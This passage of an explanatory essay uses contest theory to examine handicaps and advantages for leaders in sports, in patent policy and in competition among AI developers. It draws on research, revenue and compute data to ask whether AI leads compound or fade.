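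The results don't show an immediate narrowing of the field. Red Bull won the 2022 championship, and its allowance then fell to 63 percent because the FIA also punished it for breaking the spending cap. Red Bull still won 21 of the 22 races in 2023. In 2024, four teams won races, Red Bull finished third, and McLaren, which had finished fifth two years earlier, won the title. McLaren won again in 2025 with the champion's small allowance.

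The later convergence fits the idea that less testing hurts a leader with a delay, but it fits other explanations equally well. A cap on team spending, set at $145 million with some large exclusions, began in 2021 and forced the richest teams to cut back. New technical rules in 2022 made every team design a new kind of car, and Red Bull got it right first. The rules then stayed broadly stable until 2026, which gave rivals time to study the best designs and catch up.

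Championship results can't separate these causes, because the cap and the technical rules applied to all teams over the same years. Comparing teams that finished a few points apart but received different allowances would better isolate the handicap's effect, although the effect of a five-percentage-point difference may be too small to detect. The 2023 season rules out a strong short-term effect, since the most restricted team was also the most dominant.

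### Ballast for winning drivers

Touring-car racing, which uses modified road cars, slows successful drivers more directly. In the 2018 British Touring Car Championship, the points leader began each race weekend with 75 kilograms of extra weight, about 6 percent of the car's total, and the drivers behind carried less. In 2022, the series replaced this ballast with limits on how long leading drivers could use their hybrid motors. It dropped the hybrids for 2025 and varied turbo boost instead.

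The handicap helps everyone behind the leader at the next event. A driver can shed the added weight only by giving up championship points, which makes little sense for someone trying to win the championship.

Drivers lose less by holding back early in the season than late, the reverse of the pattern in basketball. In the top class of Super GT, a Japanese series for faster sports cars, each championship point has added two kilograms to the car. The organizers halve the weight for the second-last race and remove it for the last, so the title race ends on equal terms. A point won in the first race therefore slows the car for most of the season, while a point won near the end has almost no effect on later races.

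### When the choice makes no difference

Some games give one player an advantage, such as serving first or playing white in chess. A series can give that advantage to the winner of the previous game, as badminton does with the serve, or to the loser. Favoring the winner would seem to protect a lead, and favoring the loser to erode it.

Kingston and Anderson proved in the 1970s that the choice often doesn't affect who wins the series. Suppose X and Y play a best-of-three, X has the better role in the first game and whoever has it wins with probability 0.6:

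| Who gets the better role next | X wins the series | First-game winner wins the series | Chance of a third game |
|---|---|---|---|
| The winner of the last game | 55.2% | 76% | 40% |
| The loser of the last game | 55.2% | 76% | 60% |
| The players alternate | 55.2% | 76% | 52% |

To see why, imagine that the players always complete all three games, even after one of them has won twice. The extra game can't change the winner, so the organizer can give either player the better role in that game. Under each rule, the organizer can use this choice to give X the better role twice and Y once. Whoever wins more of the three games then wins the series, and the order of the roles doesn't matter.

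In *First-Mover Advantage in Two-Sided Competitions*, Ruffle and Volij (2012) state the condition for a series of 2k + 1 identical games, each with only a winner and a loser. Before the series is decided, the player who starts with the better role must have it no more than k + 1 times, and the other player no more than k times.

Ruffle and Volij tested the theorem with 288 participants at Ben-Gurion University in Israel. Pairs played best-of-nine series of a computer game called Duel, in which two players, each with one bullet, take turns stepping closer or firing. Waiting improves a player's aim but lets the opponent shoot first, and a player who misses loses. Each participant played eight series against different opponents, under one of four rules. The fourth rule gave one player the better role for the first five games and gave it to the opponent for the rest.

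| | Winner gets the role | Loser gets the role | Theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Series won by the first-game winner | About two thirds | 64.6% | 65.3% under either rule |
| Average number of games | 6.85 | 7.81 | Longer if the loser gets the role |
| Series that ended 5–0 | 81 of 288 | 1 of 288 | About 70 and 3 |

The player who started in the better role won between 54.5 and 58 percent of series under the four rules, close to the predicted 56.2 percent. Players chose the theoretically best move only 56 percent of the time, and more often under some rules than others. But both players in a series erred about equally, so the mistakes didn't favor either one. With 288 series per rule, the experiment could have missed differences of several percentage points.

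The theorem assumes that trying harder has no downside for players. When it has one, as in Barbieri and Serena's best-of-three series, a catch-up rule does lower the first winner's chance of winning the series. The role-assignment result therefore fits a chess match between two players who always do their best better than a long season in which teams can save money or rest their stars.

### Which rules keep losing from paying?

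If a draft depends only on final records and gives worse teams better picks, a team with nothing else to play for gains by losing. Equal odds, as in 1985, remove the incentive to lose, but they also stop giving the worst teams extra help. The 2027 lottery reverses that incentive for the teams at the bottom and creates a new one for teams just below the play-in.

Other designs change which results count. Munro and Banchio, whose work Scientific American describes, propose ranking teams for the draft by their records up to an early cutoff date, when most teams still hope to reach the playoffs. NBA officials worry that teams that care most about the draft would then tank from the first game. The WNBA combines the records of two seasons, which reduces the reward for any one loss but also delays help to a team that suddenly becomes bad.

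*Carry-Over Lottery Allocation* (2026) proposes a lottery that takes several years into account. Even this works only if teams prefer playoff success to a place in the lottery, and they may not in a year with exceptional new players. The paper suggests identifying such years and admitting as many playoff teams to the lottery as necessary.

Motor racing mostly avoids deliberate losing because teams and drivers compete for prize money or points until the last race, and dropping one place brings only a little help. An NBA team could be in a similar position if late-season wins still earned it something valuable, such as a larger share of league revenue. The size of the help also matters. A racing team has little reason to lose a race for five percentage points of wind-tunnel time, but an NBA team might accept a whole season of defeats for the chance to draft a future superstar.

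## Should technology policy protect leaders or help followers?

Governments can also favor past winners or past losers. A patent protects the firm that innovated first. The European Commission instead helped followers in 2004, when it ordered Microsoft to share secret information about its operating system with other software companies.

In a contest with a set number of rounds, a leader has less to protect as the end approaches. Rivalry between firms has no fixed last round, so a firm with a technological lead can keep extending it. Models of rivalry between firms mostly support a mixed policy, with little protection for small leads and more for large ones.

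### Why level firms innovate hardest

*Competition, Imitation and Growth with Step-by-Step Innovation* (Aghion, Harris and colleagues, 2000) models industries with two firms each. When the leader's research succeeds, the firm's costs fall and it moves one step further ahead. When the laggard (usually called the follower in this literature) succeeds, it only draws level and needs a second success to take the lead.

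A firm's research effort depends on how much a success would add to its profit. When two firms have equal technology, they compete away much of each other's profit, so each has a lot to gain by getting ahead. A leader has less to gain because it already earns most of what it can, and a follower has less to gain because catching up only brings it into hard competition with an equal. Firms therefore do the most research when they are level. The industry's best technology also advances faster then, because both firms are trying to improve it, whereas a follower's research only repeats what the leader has already done.

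Letting followers copy the leader has two opposite effects. In the simplest version of the model, a firm can be at most one step ahead. Suppose a leader earns 1 a year, and followers and level firms earn nothing. A firm that averages x innovations a year pays 5x² for them, and future profits lose 5 percent of their value per year. The paper's equations then give these results:

| Average wait before the follower can copy for free | Innovations a year, each level firm | Successes a year, follower's own research | Share of time the firms are level | Advances in the best technology per century |
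|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited | 0.40 | 0.15 | 16% | 12.8 |
| 10 years | 0.32 | 0.10 | 24% | 15.2 |
| 2.5 years | 0.18 | 0.03 | 54% | 19.8 |
| 1 year | 0.09 | 0.004 | 85% | 15.4 |

Easier copying makes a lead less valuable, so every firm does less research. But it also keeps the firms level more of the time, and up to a point this second effect outweighs the first.

Aghion and colleagues find that a little copying speeds up growth in most of their calculations, but a lot of copying always slows it down. Even a little copying harms growth in an industry where products are nearly identical and innovations aren't very large. Das and Klein (2020) similarly find that in a patent race between two firms, the expected time to a breakthrough is shortest at an intermediate level of patent protection.

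### More protection for bigger leads

*Intellectual Property Rights Policy, Competition and Innovation* (Acemoglu and Akcigit, 2012) finds that the best policy gives stronger patent protection to firms that are further ahead, even though firms far ahead do the least research.

In their model, patents expire at random, at a rate the government can vary with the size of the lead. When a patent expires, the follower copies the technology and draws level. In a simple case where a lead can be at most two steps, a one-step leader makes 0.1 more innovations a year if patents on one-step leads expire at a rate of 0.1 a year, but 0.2 fewer if patents on two-step leads expire at that rate. Applying the same rate to both therefore reduces the one-step leader's research.

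A firm with an insecure one-step lead works harder because a second step would make the lead safe. Acemoglu and Akcigit call this a "trickle-down" effect, since protecting large leads also motivates every firm with a smaller one. In a two-round contest, promising the first-round winner an advantage in the second round raises first-round effort in the same way.

They then calculate the best policy for a whole economy with many such industries and no limit on the size of a lead:

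| | Full protection for every lead | Best policy |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to expiry, lead of one step | Unlimited | 1.4 years |
| Average time to expiry, lead of two steps | Unlimited | 12.5 years |
| Average time to expiry, lead of three or more | Unlimited | Unlimited |
| Innovations a year, one-step leader | 0.29 | 0.41 |
| Innovations a year, each level firm | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| Successes a year, follower one step behind | 0.22 | 0.12 |
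| Industries with level firms | 24% | 46% |
| Workers in research | 3.2% | 2.8% |
| Annual growth | 1.86% | 2.04% |
| Welfare index | 683.0 | 692.1 |

In Acemoglu and Akcigit's model, a government that has to treat all leads alike can't do better than full protection. This fits the exception that Aghion and colleagues found, because the products in the model are identical and the innovations are small.

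The best policy also helps followers a great deal. A firm one step behind is about six times as likely to catch up through the expiry of the leader's patent as through its own research. The paper's growth formula implies that level industries produce about 55 percent of all advances under this policy, up from 44 percent. Growth rises partly because leaders try harder and partly because more industries are level.

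The welfare figures are less convincing than the growth figures. Faster growth contributes only 0.7 points of the 9.1-point welfare gain, and the rest comes from a reported 52 percent rise in initial consumption. That rise is hard to reconcile with the paper's other results, in which profits are only about 5 percent of output and the number of production workers rises by less than half a percent. The best policy would still come out ahead without the rise in consumption, but by much less.

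#### What the calculation assumes

Acemoglu and Akcigit assume that each innovation raises productivity by 5 percent and that doubling a firm's research staff produces about 27 percent more innovations. They set the overall productivity of research so that the economy grows by 1.86 percent a year under full protection. Other plausible values for the size of innovations and the returns to research staff give the same pattern.

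Other assumptions are harder to check. In the model, every industry has exactly two firms, and nobody else can enter. The calculation compares long-run outcomes and leaves out the transition from one policy to another. The government must also be able to measure each firm's lead. Acemoglu and Akcigit say they did not set out to derive practical policy advice.

The government would be tempted to break its promise by canceling the patents of a firm three steps ahead, because that would restore close competition. A sales manager who promises the first winner a better territory faces the same temptation.

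### The case for helping followers

In the calculation above, a follower closes any gap with one success, so followers often catch up without government help. Acemoglu and Akcigit also study a version in which each success closes only one step of the gap. In that version, if patents last 50 years on average, firms are level in only 2 percent of industries, and profits are 44 percent of output.

The best uniform policy in this version cuts the average patent life from 50 years to 9. Annual growth falls from 2.5 to 2.3 percent, but consumers gain from lower prices. The reported gain in initial consumption, about 19-fold, is again implausibly large, but under the paper's welfare formula a gain of about 4 percent would offset the slower growth.

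If the policy can depend on the size of the lead, average patent life rises from 1.4 years for a one-step lead to about 12 years for a lead of five steps or more, which is still only a quarter of the original 50 years. Growth then returns to 2.5 percent.

A government can also let followers use the leader's technology for a fee. Acemoglu and Akcigit find that firms wouldn't agree to such licenses themselves, because the leader would lose more than the follower would gain. The government would have to impose them, with higher fees when the leader is further ahead.

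The largest gain comes from letting followers improve directly on the leader's technology and overtake the leader, because their research then advances the best technology instead of repeating earlier work. A follower owes the leader a fee if a court finds that it infringed the leader's patent, which is assumed to happen one time in ten in the model. When the government can combine this policy with the others, growth rises from 2.5 percent under full protection to 3.3 percent.

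Helping a follower catch up can lower welfare even if research doesn't change. Ferrett (2006), in *On the Welfare Effects of Productivity Catch-Up by Laggard Firms*, finds that this can happen in the short run if the initial gap is large, because the follower wins sales from the leader while it is still the less efficient producer. Over a longer period, firms adjust their research, and catch-up can then raise welfare.

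### When leads grow without help

The case for protecting a leader is weaker if its lead would grow anyway. In *A Model of the Evolution of Duopoly*, Budd, Harris and Vickers (1993) find that the gap between two firms tends to widen or narrow toward whatever size gives them the highest combined payoff.

Suppose a leader earns 10 a year, a follower earns 1, and two level firms earn 4 each. The leader loses 6 if the follower catches up, while the follower gains only 3, so the leader has more reason to spend on research. If level firms instead earned 6 each, the leader would lose 4 and the follower would gain 5. The leader loses more than the follower gains whenever the two firms earn more in total with one ahead than with both level. This always holds in the model of Aghion and colleagues, where firms compete hardest when they are level.

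Research costs matter too, because rivalry also tends to move toward positions where the firms can spend less on research. Budd and colleagues show by simulation that this tendency can reinforce itself, since the firms' efforts determine where the rivalry is heading, which in turn affects their efforts. In some equilibria, the follower works harder than the leader even though every other effect favors the leader.

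#### Costs that fall with experience

A firm can also build a lead by selling more, if experience lowers its costs. Cabral and Riordan (1994), in *The Learning Curve, Market Dominance, and Predatory Pricing*, give conditions under which such a lead reinforces itself, so that the firm with more past sales is more likely to make the next one. Effort mostly takes the form of price cuts, with firms giving up profit now to gain experience.

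Suppose two firms sell identical products to three buyers, one after another. A firm's first unit costs it 10 to make, and later units cost 7. Whoever makes the first sale can charge the other two buyers just under 10 and earn about 3 from each. Both firms therefore cut their first price to 4, which is 6 below cost. The loser doesn't cut its price for the second buyer, because catching up would only lead to a price war in which neither firm makes a profit.

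The follower has more reason to compete if buyers' tastes differ, since two equally experienced firms can then both make a profit. The cost gap can also close by itself, because a follower that still makes some sales keeps reducing its costs after the leader has nothing more to learn. A leak of the leader's know-how would also help close the gap.

#### Products that improve with user data

User data, like experience, can lower a firm's costs. In *Competing with Big Data* (2021), Prüfer and Schottmüller model two firms that repeatedly invest in quality. A firm with more data about its users can improve quality at lower cost, so gaining users makes it cheaper to attract more. Prüfer and Schottmüller find that such markets tend toward monopoly under mild conditions. The follower then invests little because matching the leader costs too much, and the leader invests little because nobody threatens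 it.

The result reverses if the firms have to share their user data. Sharing weakens incentives much as easy copying does, since firms have less reason to compete for users whose data will also help their rivals. But firms collect much of this data as a by-product of serving customers, so having to share it may discourage effort less than having to share an invention that took years of research.

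*Data-Enabled Learning, Network Effects, and Competitive Advantage* (Hagiu and Wright, 2023) shows that a leader's advantage depends on how quickly a product improves as data accumulates. Suppose quality rises by one point each time a firm's data grows tenfold, and the leader has 100 million records while the follower has 10 million. Another 10 million records would add about 0.04 points to the leader's quality but 0.30 to the follower's. The follower therefore has more to gain from each new user, although it has to attract them with a worse product. If quality instead rose in proportion to data, each record would add the same amount for both firms, and the leader could stay ahead more easily.

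Hagiu and Wright also distinguish between learning from all users together and learning about each user separately. A product that has adapted to one person's habits is harder for that person to leave, even if a rival's product is just as good for a new user. A follower may then do better by seeking new customers than by trying to win over the leader's customers.

### Answering a lead with risk

A follower can also respond to a lead by taking more risk, without spending more. *Go for Broke or Play It Safe?* (Anderson and Cabral, 2007) studies two rivals who choose how risky their progress is but can't change its average speed. Patient rivals take risks when they are far behind and play safe when they are far ahead. A distant follower loses little if a gamble fails, and may get back into contention if it succeeds.

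*Hail Mary Pass* (Liu, 2023) lets a gamble change average progress too and allows firms to quit. Two firms pay a fixed cost for as long as they compete, and each chooses between steady progress and a gamble. The firm that is ahead when the breakthrough comes wins the prize.

In this model, the follower gambles for as long as it stays in the race, even if gambling is slower on average than steady work. If the follower played safe, the leader could do the same and keep its lead, so the follower would be spending money on a race it was sure to lose.

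Suppose the prize is worth 100, competing costs 5 a year, and the leader has a 10 percent chance of a breakthrough each year. Future payoffs lose 5 percent of their value per year. On average, the gamble yields as much progress as steady work, but a year's result is typically about a year's progress above or below that average. Solving Liu's equations with these numbers shows that the follower gambles until it is about 1.5 years of steady work behind, then quits. It would quit at about 2.6 years behind if the prize doubled, and at about 0.8 if the gamble were half as variable. Without the gamble, it would quit as soon as it fell behind.

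The leader chooses steady work in this example. If the gamble is slightly faster on average, the leader also gambles, but only when the follower is close to quitting. The leader would then be sure of the prize if the gamble succeeded, because the follower would quit, and would still be well ahead if it failed. If the gamble is 5 percent faster on average, the leader starts gambling when another 0.7 years of lead would make the follower quit. If the gamble is fast enough, both firms always gamble.

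Liu also asks how to divide a fixed prize budget when the follower could make the breakthrough itself. Giving everything to the winner is best when the budget is small. With a large enough budget, an almost equal split keeps both firms in the race permanently, which brings the breakthrough sooner. But the firms in Liu's model choose only whether to compete and how much risk to take, so the model leaves out the fall in effort that an almost equal split would normally cause.

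## How does a lead in AI development carry over to the next round?

Each generation of AI models works much like a round of a contest, though the competition between developers has no formal rounds. Developers spend money, researchers' time and computing power on a new model, and those with the best models win customers and investors until the next generation arrives. Several developers can sell models at once, so winning means getting a larger share of the market, not all of it.

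A win can help a developer in the next round by giving it a head start, lowering its cost of effort or making the next win worth more to it. The difference matters in an industry growing as fast as AI, because a fixed head start counts for less as both developers grow. Suppose two developers each have 10 units of computing power, the leader has 10 more left from its last win, and a developer's chance of building the better model equals its share of the total. The leader's chance is then 67 percent. If each developer's first 10 units grow by a factor of 2.6 every year and the leader's extra 10 stay fixed, the leader's chance falls to 58 percent after one year and 53 percent after two.

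Growth therefore dilutes a head start but not a cost advantage. A leader that gets twice as much research from every unit keeps its 67 percent no matter how large both sides become.

### Revenue, investment and computing power

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published its accounts in the fall of 2026 because it was preparing to sell shares to the public. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports revenue of $17 billion for the quarter, up from $11.6 billion the quarter before and $1.4 billion a year earlier. The research group Epoch AI estimates in *Our latest work* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing power and infrastructure in the same quarter, or almost 60 cents for every dollar of revenue. Part of that spending goes to answering customers' requests and doesn't help build the next model.

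Most contest models assume that anyone can borrow, so revenue from an earlier win gives the winner an advantage only if rivals pay more to raise money or can't raise it. In that case, the revenue has the same effect as a lower cost of effort.

Fast growth can make a winner's effort more expensive for a while. Anthropic was short of cheap computing power, not money. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculates that it had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, links the quarter's loss to capacity bought on short contracts, which Anthropic says costs significantly more than capacity under its multi-year deals. Its adjusted operating margin fell from 19 to 15 percent, largely for this reason.

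Over several years, the effect may reverse. Anthropic has committed to spend about $895 billion, mostly on computing power and infrastructure, and expects long-term capacity to replace more expensive capacity. Few companies could sign such contracts without a record of rapid growth. If the contracts give Anthropic cheaper capacity than its rivals can get, its past success will have lowered its cost of effort.

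Having many customers also makes the next win worth more, because a developer can sell the same improvement to all of them at once. But customers will leave if the price is too high. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was about $600 million lower than it would have been without discounts and the price cuts that came with new model versions.

Revenue figures are hard to compare between companies because a company can count either the full value of sales through partners or only its own share. Annualized figures also scale a recent period's revenue up to a full year, whereas Anthropic's $17 billion is actual revenue for three months.

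#### Computing power already in place

A developer's existing computing power is the clearest case of a head start. Like the raffle tickets that winners carried forward in Deck and colleagues' experiment, it counts in the next round without a new purchase.

Computing power also isn't tied to a particular model. In August 2026, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons, and the computing power used for one kind of training for Astra-class models fell by 59 percent in a week. According to OpenAI's September 2026 report *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI*, other models took up an amount equal to about 85 percent of that drop. A developer whose current model disappoints can therefore use most of its head start on the next one.

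### User data

A developer can learn from conversations with users where its model fails, which makes the next model cheaper to improve. In Prüfer and Schottmüller's model, this kind of cost advantage tends to produce a monopoly, but the size of the effect in AI development is uncertain because there is no standard measure of how much a month of conversations adds to the next model. Hagiu and Wright's analysis implies that the leader's extra data helps little if it mostly repeats what the developer already knows. It would help more if users kept bringing new kinds of work, such as tasks that take an AI system several days.

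A developer can also lose customers by keeping data. Mowshowitz lists data retention in Anthropic's Fable model as one of the reasons the company had a difficult third quarter.

### AI that speeds up AI research

A developer can use its best model to help build the next one, which lowers the cost of research. OpenAI's researchers hand tasks to coding agents, AI systems that write and run programs on their own. OpenAI's November 2026 report *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* estimates how often the agents finish without human help:

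| Time the task would take a person | Success rate, March 2026 | Success rate, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

From August to mid-October, agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved watching training runs for problems but only 25 percent of tasks that involved writing code to run finished models. OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed which tasks they give the agents, so better models may not explain the whole rise.

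In a survey for the same report, the median researcher was willing to give up 40 percent of their team's staff, or 30 percent of its computing power, to keep the agents. Taken literally, this means 60 people with agents do the work of 100 without them, so the same work costs 60 percent as much in labor. If only one of two otherwise equal rivals had agents, it would have a 62.5 percent chance of winning a Tullock contest.

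Rivals have agents too, though. If theirs saved 30 percent of staff while the leader's saved 40, the leader's chance of winning would be only 54 percent. The leader's advantage depends on the gap between its agents and its rivals'. Part of that gap comes from timing, because a developer can use a new model internally before releasing it, as The Rundown AI points out. The survey answers are also guesses about a trade that no respondent had to make.

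#### Has research actually sped up?

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had staff working at Anthropic for eleven weeks to assess how much AI research and development there was accelerating. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's scores on a combined index of benchmarks have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR is confident that faster growth in computing power for training didn't cause the change, and tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI.

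The estimate depends on how METR analyzes the benchmarks. Other reasonable choices give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gives 1.4. The tasks also have clear answers, so progress may be slower on work that doesn't.

According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), Anthropic calculates that Claude led 26 percent of its AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. Claude leads a task if it does most of it from a broad instruction, under human supervision. If that work took no time and everything else took as long as before, research would go about 1.35 times as fast. Most of a speedup close to 1.9 would therefore have to come from AI help with work that people still lead, or from causes other than AI.

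METR's estimate compares Anthropic with its own past, so it can't show whether Anthropic is increasing its lead over rivals. But faster research could widen the gap in ability even if everyone sped up equally, because a follower that stays six months behind is twice as far behind in ability when progress is twice as fast.

#### How far do the gains compound?

The gains compound if faster research produces a better model, which then makes research faster again. Forecasts of the speedup had varied widely. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026, while by METR's finding, progress is several months ahead of *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario of rapid automation. Mowshowitz thinks the data on Anthropic's internal models rule out a single jump in an otherwise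 steady pace, though the public models alone would still allow that reading.

*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (2026) gives a reason to expect less compounding. It proposes that AI agents make the easy improvements first. As of March 2026, they could advance an optimization problem by about as much as a month of professional work would, but then needed a stronger model or better supporting software to get further. Each new model would therefore bring a burst of progress followed by a stall. The stalls would slow compounding a great deal if new models took years to arrive, but much less if each burst helped produce the next model within months.

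Bottlenecks could have a similar effect. OpenAI's September report predicts that the tasks that are hardest to automate will take up more of researchers' time and limit progress, and that computing power may also limit it. Over the previous six months, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the agents' successful tasks of four to eight hours. Judgment about what to work on seems especially hard to automate. OpenAI's staff complained about the agents' research judgment, and when they sampled ideas from the development of GPT-6 Astra, they credited those ideas to people. But they said the company's Codex agent had helped produce key insights for the model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

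Lorica (2026) emphasizes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This is the best evidence for compounding so far, but outsiders can't check it because Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks from the public version. The evidence for a speedup is stronger than the evidence for any particular forecast of where it leads.

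Each round is also worth more if a lead could compound. According to Mowshowitz's reading of Anthropic's prospectus, the company's core business plan is to use AI to improve AI, and it expects to lose to its rivals otherwise. If so, the next model is valuable both for the revenue it earns and for its help in developing the model after it.

### What wears a lead down

A developer's share of the world's computing power can shrink even while its chips keep working. Epoch AI estimates that total capacity grew by a factor of 2.6 in a year, so a developer that started with 20 percent and bought nothing would have about 8 percent a year later. Capacity for running agents grew even faster, by a factor of 4.6, because newer hardware suits that work better.

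New chips are also more powerful. Broadcom's shipments of the AI chips known as TPUs rose about 65 percent from the second quarter of 2026 to the third, but the total computing power shipped doubled, so the average chip was about a fifth more powerful. These figures show how quickly a fixed stock of chips comes to count for less in the competition, but not how soon the chips fail or stop being worth the electricity they use.

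As costs fall, any given level of AI ability loses value. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites an Epoch AI estimate that the price of a given benchmark performance may be falling 10- to 1,000-fold a year, depending on the level of performance. At the fastest rate, work that costs $10 now would cost one cent a year later.

Estimates also differ by test. Another study cited in *The Price of Progress* found that costs fell about 24-fold a year on one mathematics test but only 3-fold on another. All these figures are for running a model, not building one. A follower can thus offer last year's quality cheaply but may still have to spend heavily to build a model as good as this year's best.

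Some developers also release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Epoch AI's *top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* finds that the best open models that fit on a home computer's graphics card trailed the most advanced models by a year or less. So a leader that stopped improving would soon be competing with models that are almost free to use. But leaders can use open models too. *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that prominent American developers now build products on Chinese open models.

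Knowledge of methods spreads through publications and through people. Anthropic evidently thinks its methods would help competitors. It removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, and described the cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." Such secrecy protects a cost advantage only as long as the people who know the methods stay. Researchers who change employers bring knowledge of what worked and, often just as useful, what failed. There are no figures for the rate of either kind of leakage comparable to those for chips and prices, partly because a company that copied a method has little reason to admit it.

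### Training on the leader's answers

A follower can also learn from a leader's model without knowing how the leader built it. In distillation, developers have a strong "teacher" model answer questions or demonstrate tasks, then train a smaller "student" model on the results. *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (AsiaOne, 2026) draws on a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese research papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents on the practice.

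In 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, had another OpenAI model translate them, and assembled 10,750 training examples in two languages. They used these examples to improve a model made by the Chinese company Alibaba. This method appeals to followers because they pay for an expensive answer once and can then reuse it.

In contest terms, distillation lowers the follower's cost of catching up, but it doesn't reproduce all of the teacher's abilities, and the follower still needs advanced chips. The Shanghai researchers themselves warned that relying on it too much could leave developers dependent on other companies' breakthroughs. The follower in Aghion and colleagues' model is in a similar position, because success only brings it level with the leader.

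People close to the matter disagree about how much distillation has helped. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. The documents show that distillation is widespread, but not how much of the progress it caused. Measuring that would require comparing similar models trained with and without answers from the leader's models.

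#### Barriers to catching up

Developers try to prevent this copying through their terms of use. OpenAI restricts the use of its models' output to develop competing models, with some exceptions, and Anthropic requires permission for such use. Distillation itself isn't illegal, so these terms work only if a developer can detect a violation and act on it, which is difficult across borders. When American officials raised distillation at talks in July 2026, Chinese officials defended it as a standard technique and made no concrete commitments.

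American export controls limit sales of advanced chips to China. In contest terms, this is a handicap, because it raises the cost of effort for followers there. In November 2026, the American government announced further limits. Epoch AI estimates that a large data center in Inner Mongolia, which runs on chips from the Chinese company Huawei, has 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest, in Tennessee. Comparing two sites gives only a rough idea of the gap between the two countries, and it can't show how much of that gap the controls caused.

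Chip limits also give Chinese developers more reason to distill, since copying an answer takes less computing power than finding it. Successful distillation then makes the limits less effective, so a government that wanted to preserve a lead through export controls would have to address distillation too.

### When does fading limit a lead?

Whether a lead can keep growing depends on how much of it survives until the next round. Suppose each win adds 1 unit of advantage, and half of the total fades before the next round:

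| Wins in a row | Lead right after the win | Lead at the start of the next round | Lead if nothing fades |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 0.75 | 2 |
| 3 | 1.75 | 0.875 | 3 |
| 5 | 1.94 | 0.97 | 5 |
| 10 | 1.998 | 0.999 | 10 |

The lead never exceeds 2, no matter how many rounds in a row the leader wins, because a lead of 2 would lose as much through fading as the next win adds. If the lead didn't fade, it would grow without limit as the wins continued.

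Fading also makes a lead easy to lose. After ten wins, the leader enters the next round with a lead of slightly less than 1 unit, so a single win puts the rival slightly ahead. Without fading, the rival would need ten wins to catch up. In the series that Clark and colleagues study, with a prize of 1 and a head start of 0.05 for each win, a lead of 20 wins is unassailable. If half the head start faded between rounds, the leader would always start a round with less than 0.05.

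More generally, if a share k of the lead survives each round, the lead is limited to 1/(1 − k) wins' worth, which is 2 if half survives and 10 if 90 percent does. For computing power, Epoch AI's growth figure gives a rough value of k. If a new generation of models arrives every six months, a fixed stock of chips keeps about 62 percent of its weight from one generation to the next, so the limit is about 2.6. With a year between generations, it keeps only about 38 percent, and the limit is about 1.6.

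AI that speeds up research counteracts the fading of a lead. Suppose half of the lead fades, but each unit of lead also helps the leader gain another 0.2 units on its rivals before the next round. Then 70 percent of the lead carries over, and the limit rises from 2 to 3.3 units. If each unit of lead added 0.5 units instead, the gain would cancel the fading and the lead would grow without limit. If each added more than 0.5 units, the lead would grow by a larger amount each round.

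Researchers can't yet make this calculation for the whole industry. They have estimated how fast developers' spending on computing power and the world's stock of chips grow, and how fast the price of a given benchmark score falls. They have no comparable rates for user data, staff moves or published methods, and the effect of distillation is disputed. For AI research, the existing figures measure how much faster one company works than it used to, but the calculation requires knowing how much faster a developer works than its rivals because its current model is better than theirs.

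## Do AI leads make rivals try harder or give up?

Contest theory makes three predictions about AI developers, depending on the kind of race they are in. If one breakthrough will decide the race and leads last until then, trailing developers should cut their spending, as the loser of the first match in a best-of-three series cuts effort. If each generation of models earns its own revenue and leads soon fade, leading and trailing developers should both keep spending. If a lead will soon become impossible to overturn, spending should peak just before that point and then fall.

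### Who has led, and for how long?

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from more than 50 benchmarks into one score. By this measure, OpenAI's GPT-4 led for 352 days after its release in March 2023. Epoch AI counts 17 later leaders through June 2026. None stayed on top for 100 days, and the median lead was about seven weeks. Epoch's scores and release dates give this sequence for the last part of that period:

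| Model in first place | Developer | From | Score | Days in first place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | August 7, 2025 | 150.0 | 61 |
| GPT-5 Pro | OpenAI | October 7, 2025 | 150.5 | 42 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | November 18, 2025 | 153.4 | 23 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | OpenAI | December 11, 2025 | 154.7 | 56 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | OpenAI | February 5, 2026 | 155.9 | 28 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | OpenAI | March 5, 2026 | 157.9 | 49 |
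| GPT-5.5 Pro | OpenAI | April 23, 2026 | 161.3 | Still first in June |

The leads look short partly because OpenAI mostly replaced its own models. The company held first place for all but about three weeks of this period. But its margins were thin. In June 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 came within 0.3 points of GPT-5.5 Pro, whose true score could plausibly have been from 158 to 170.

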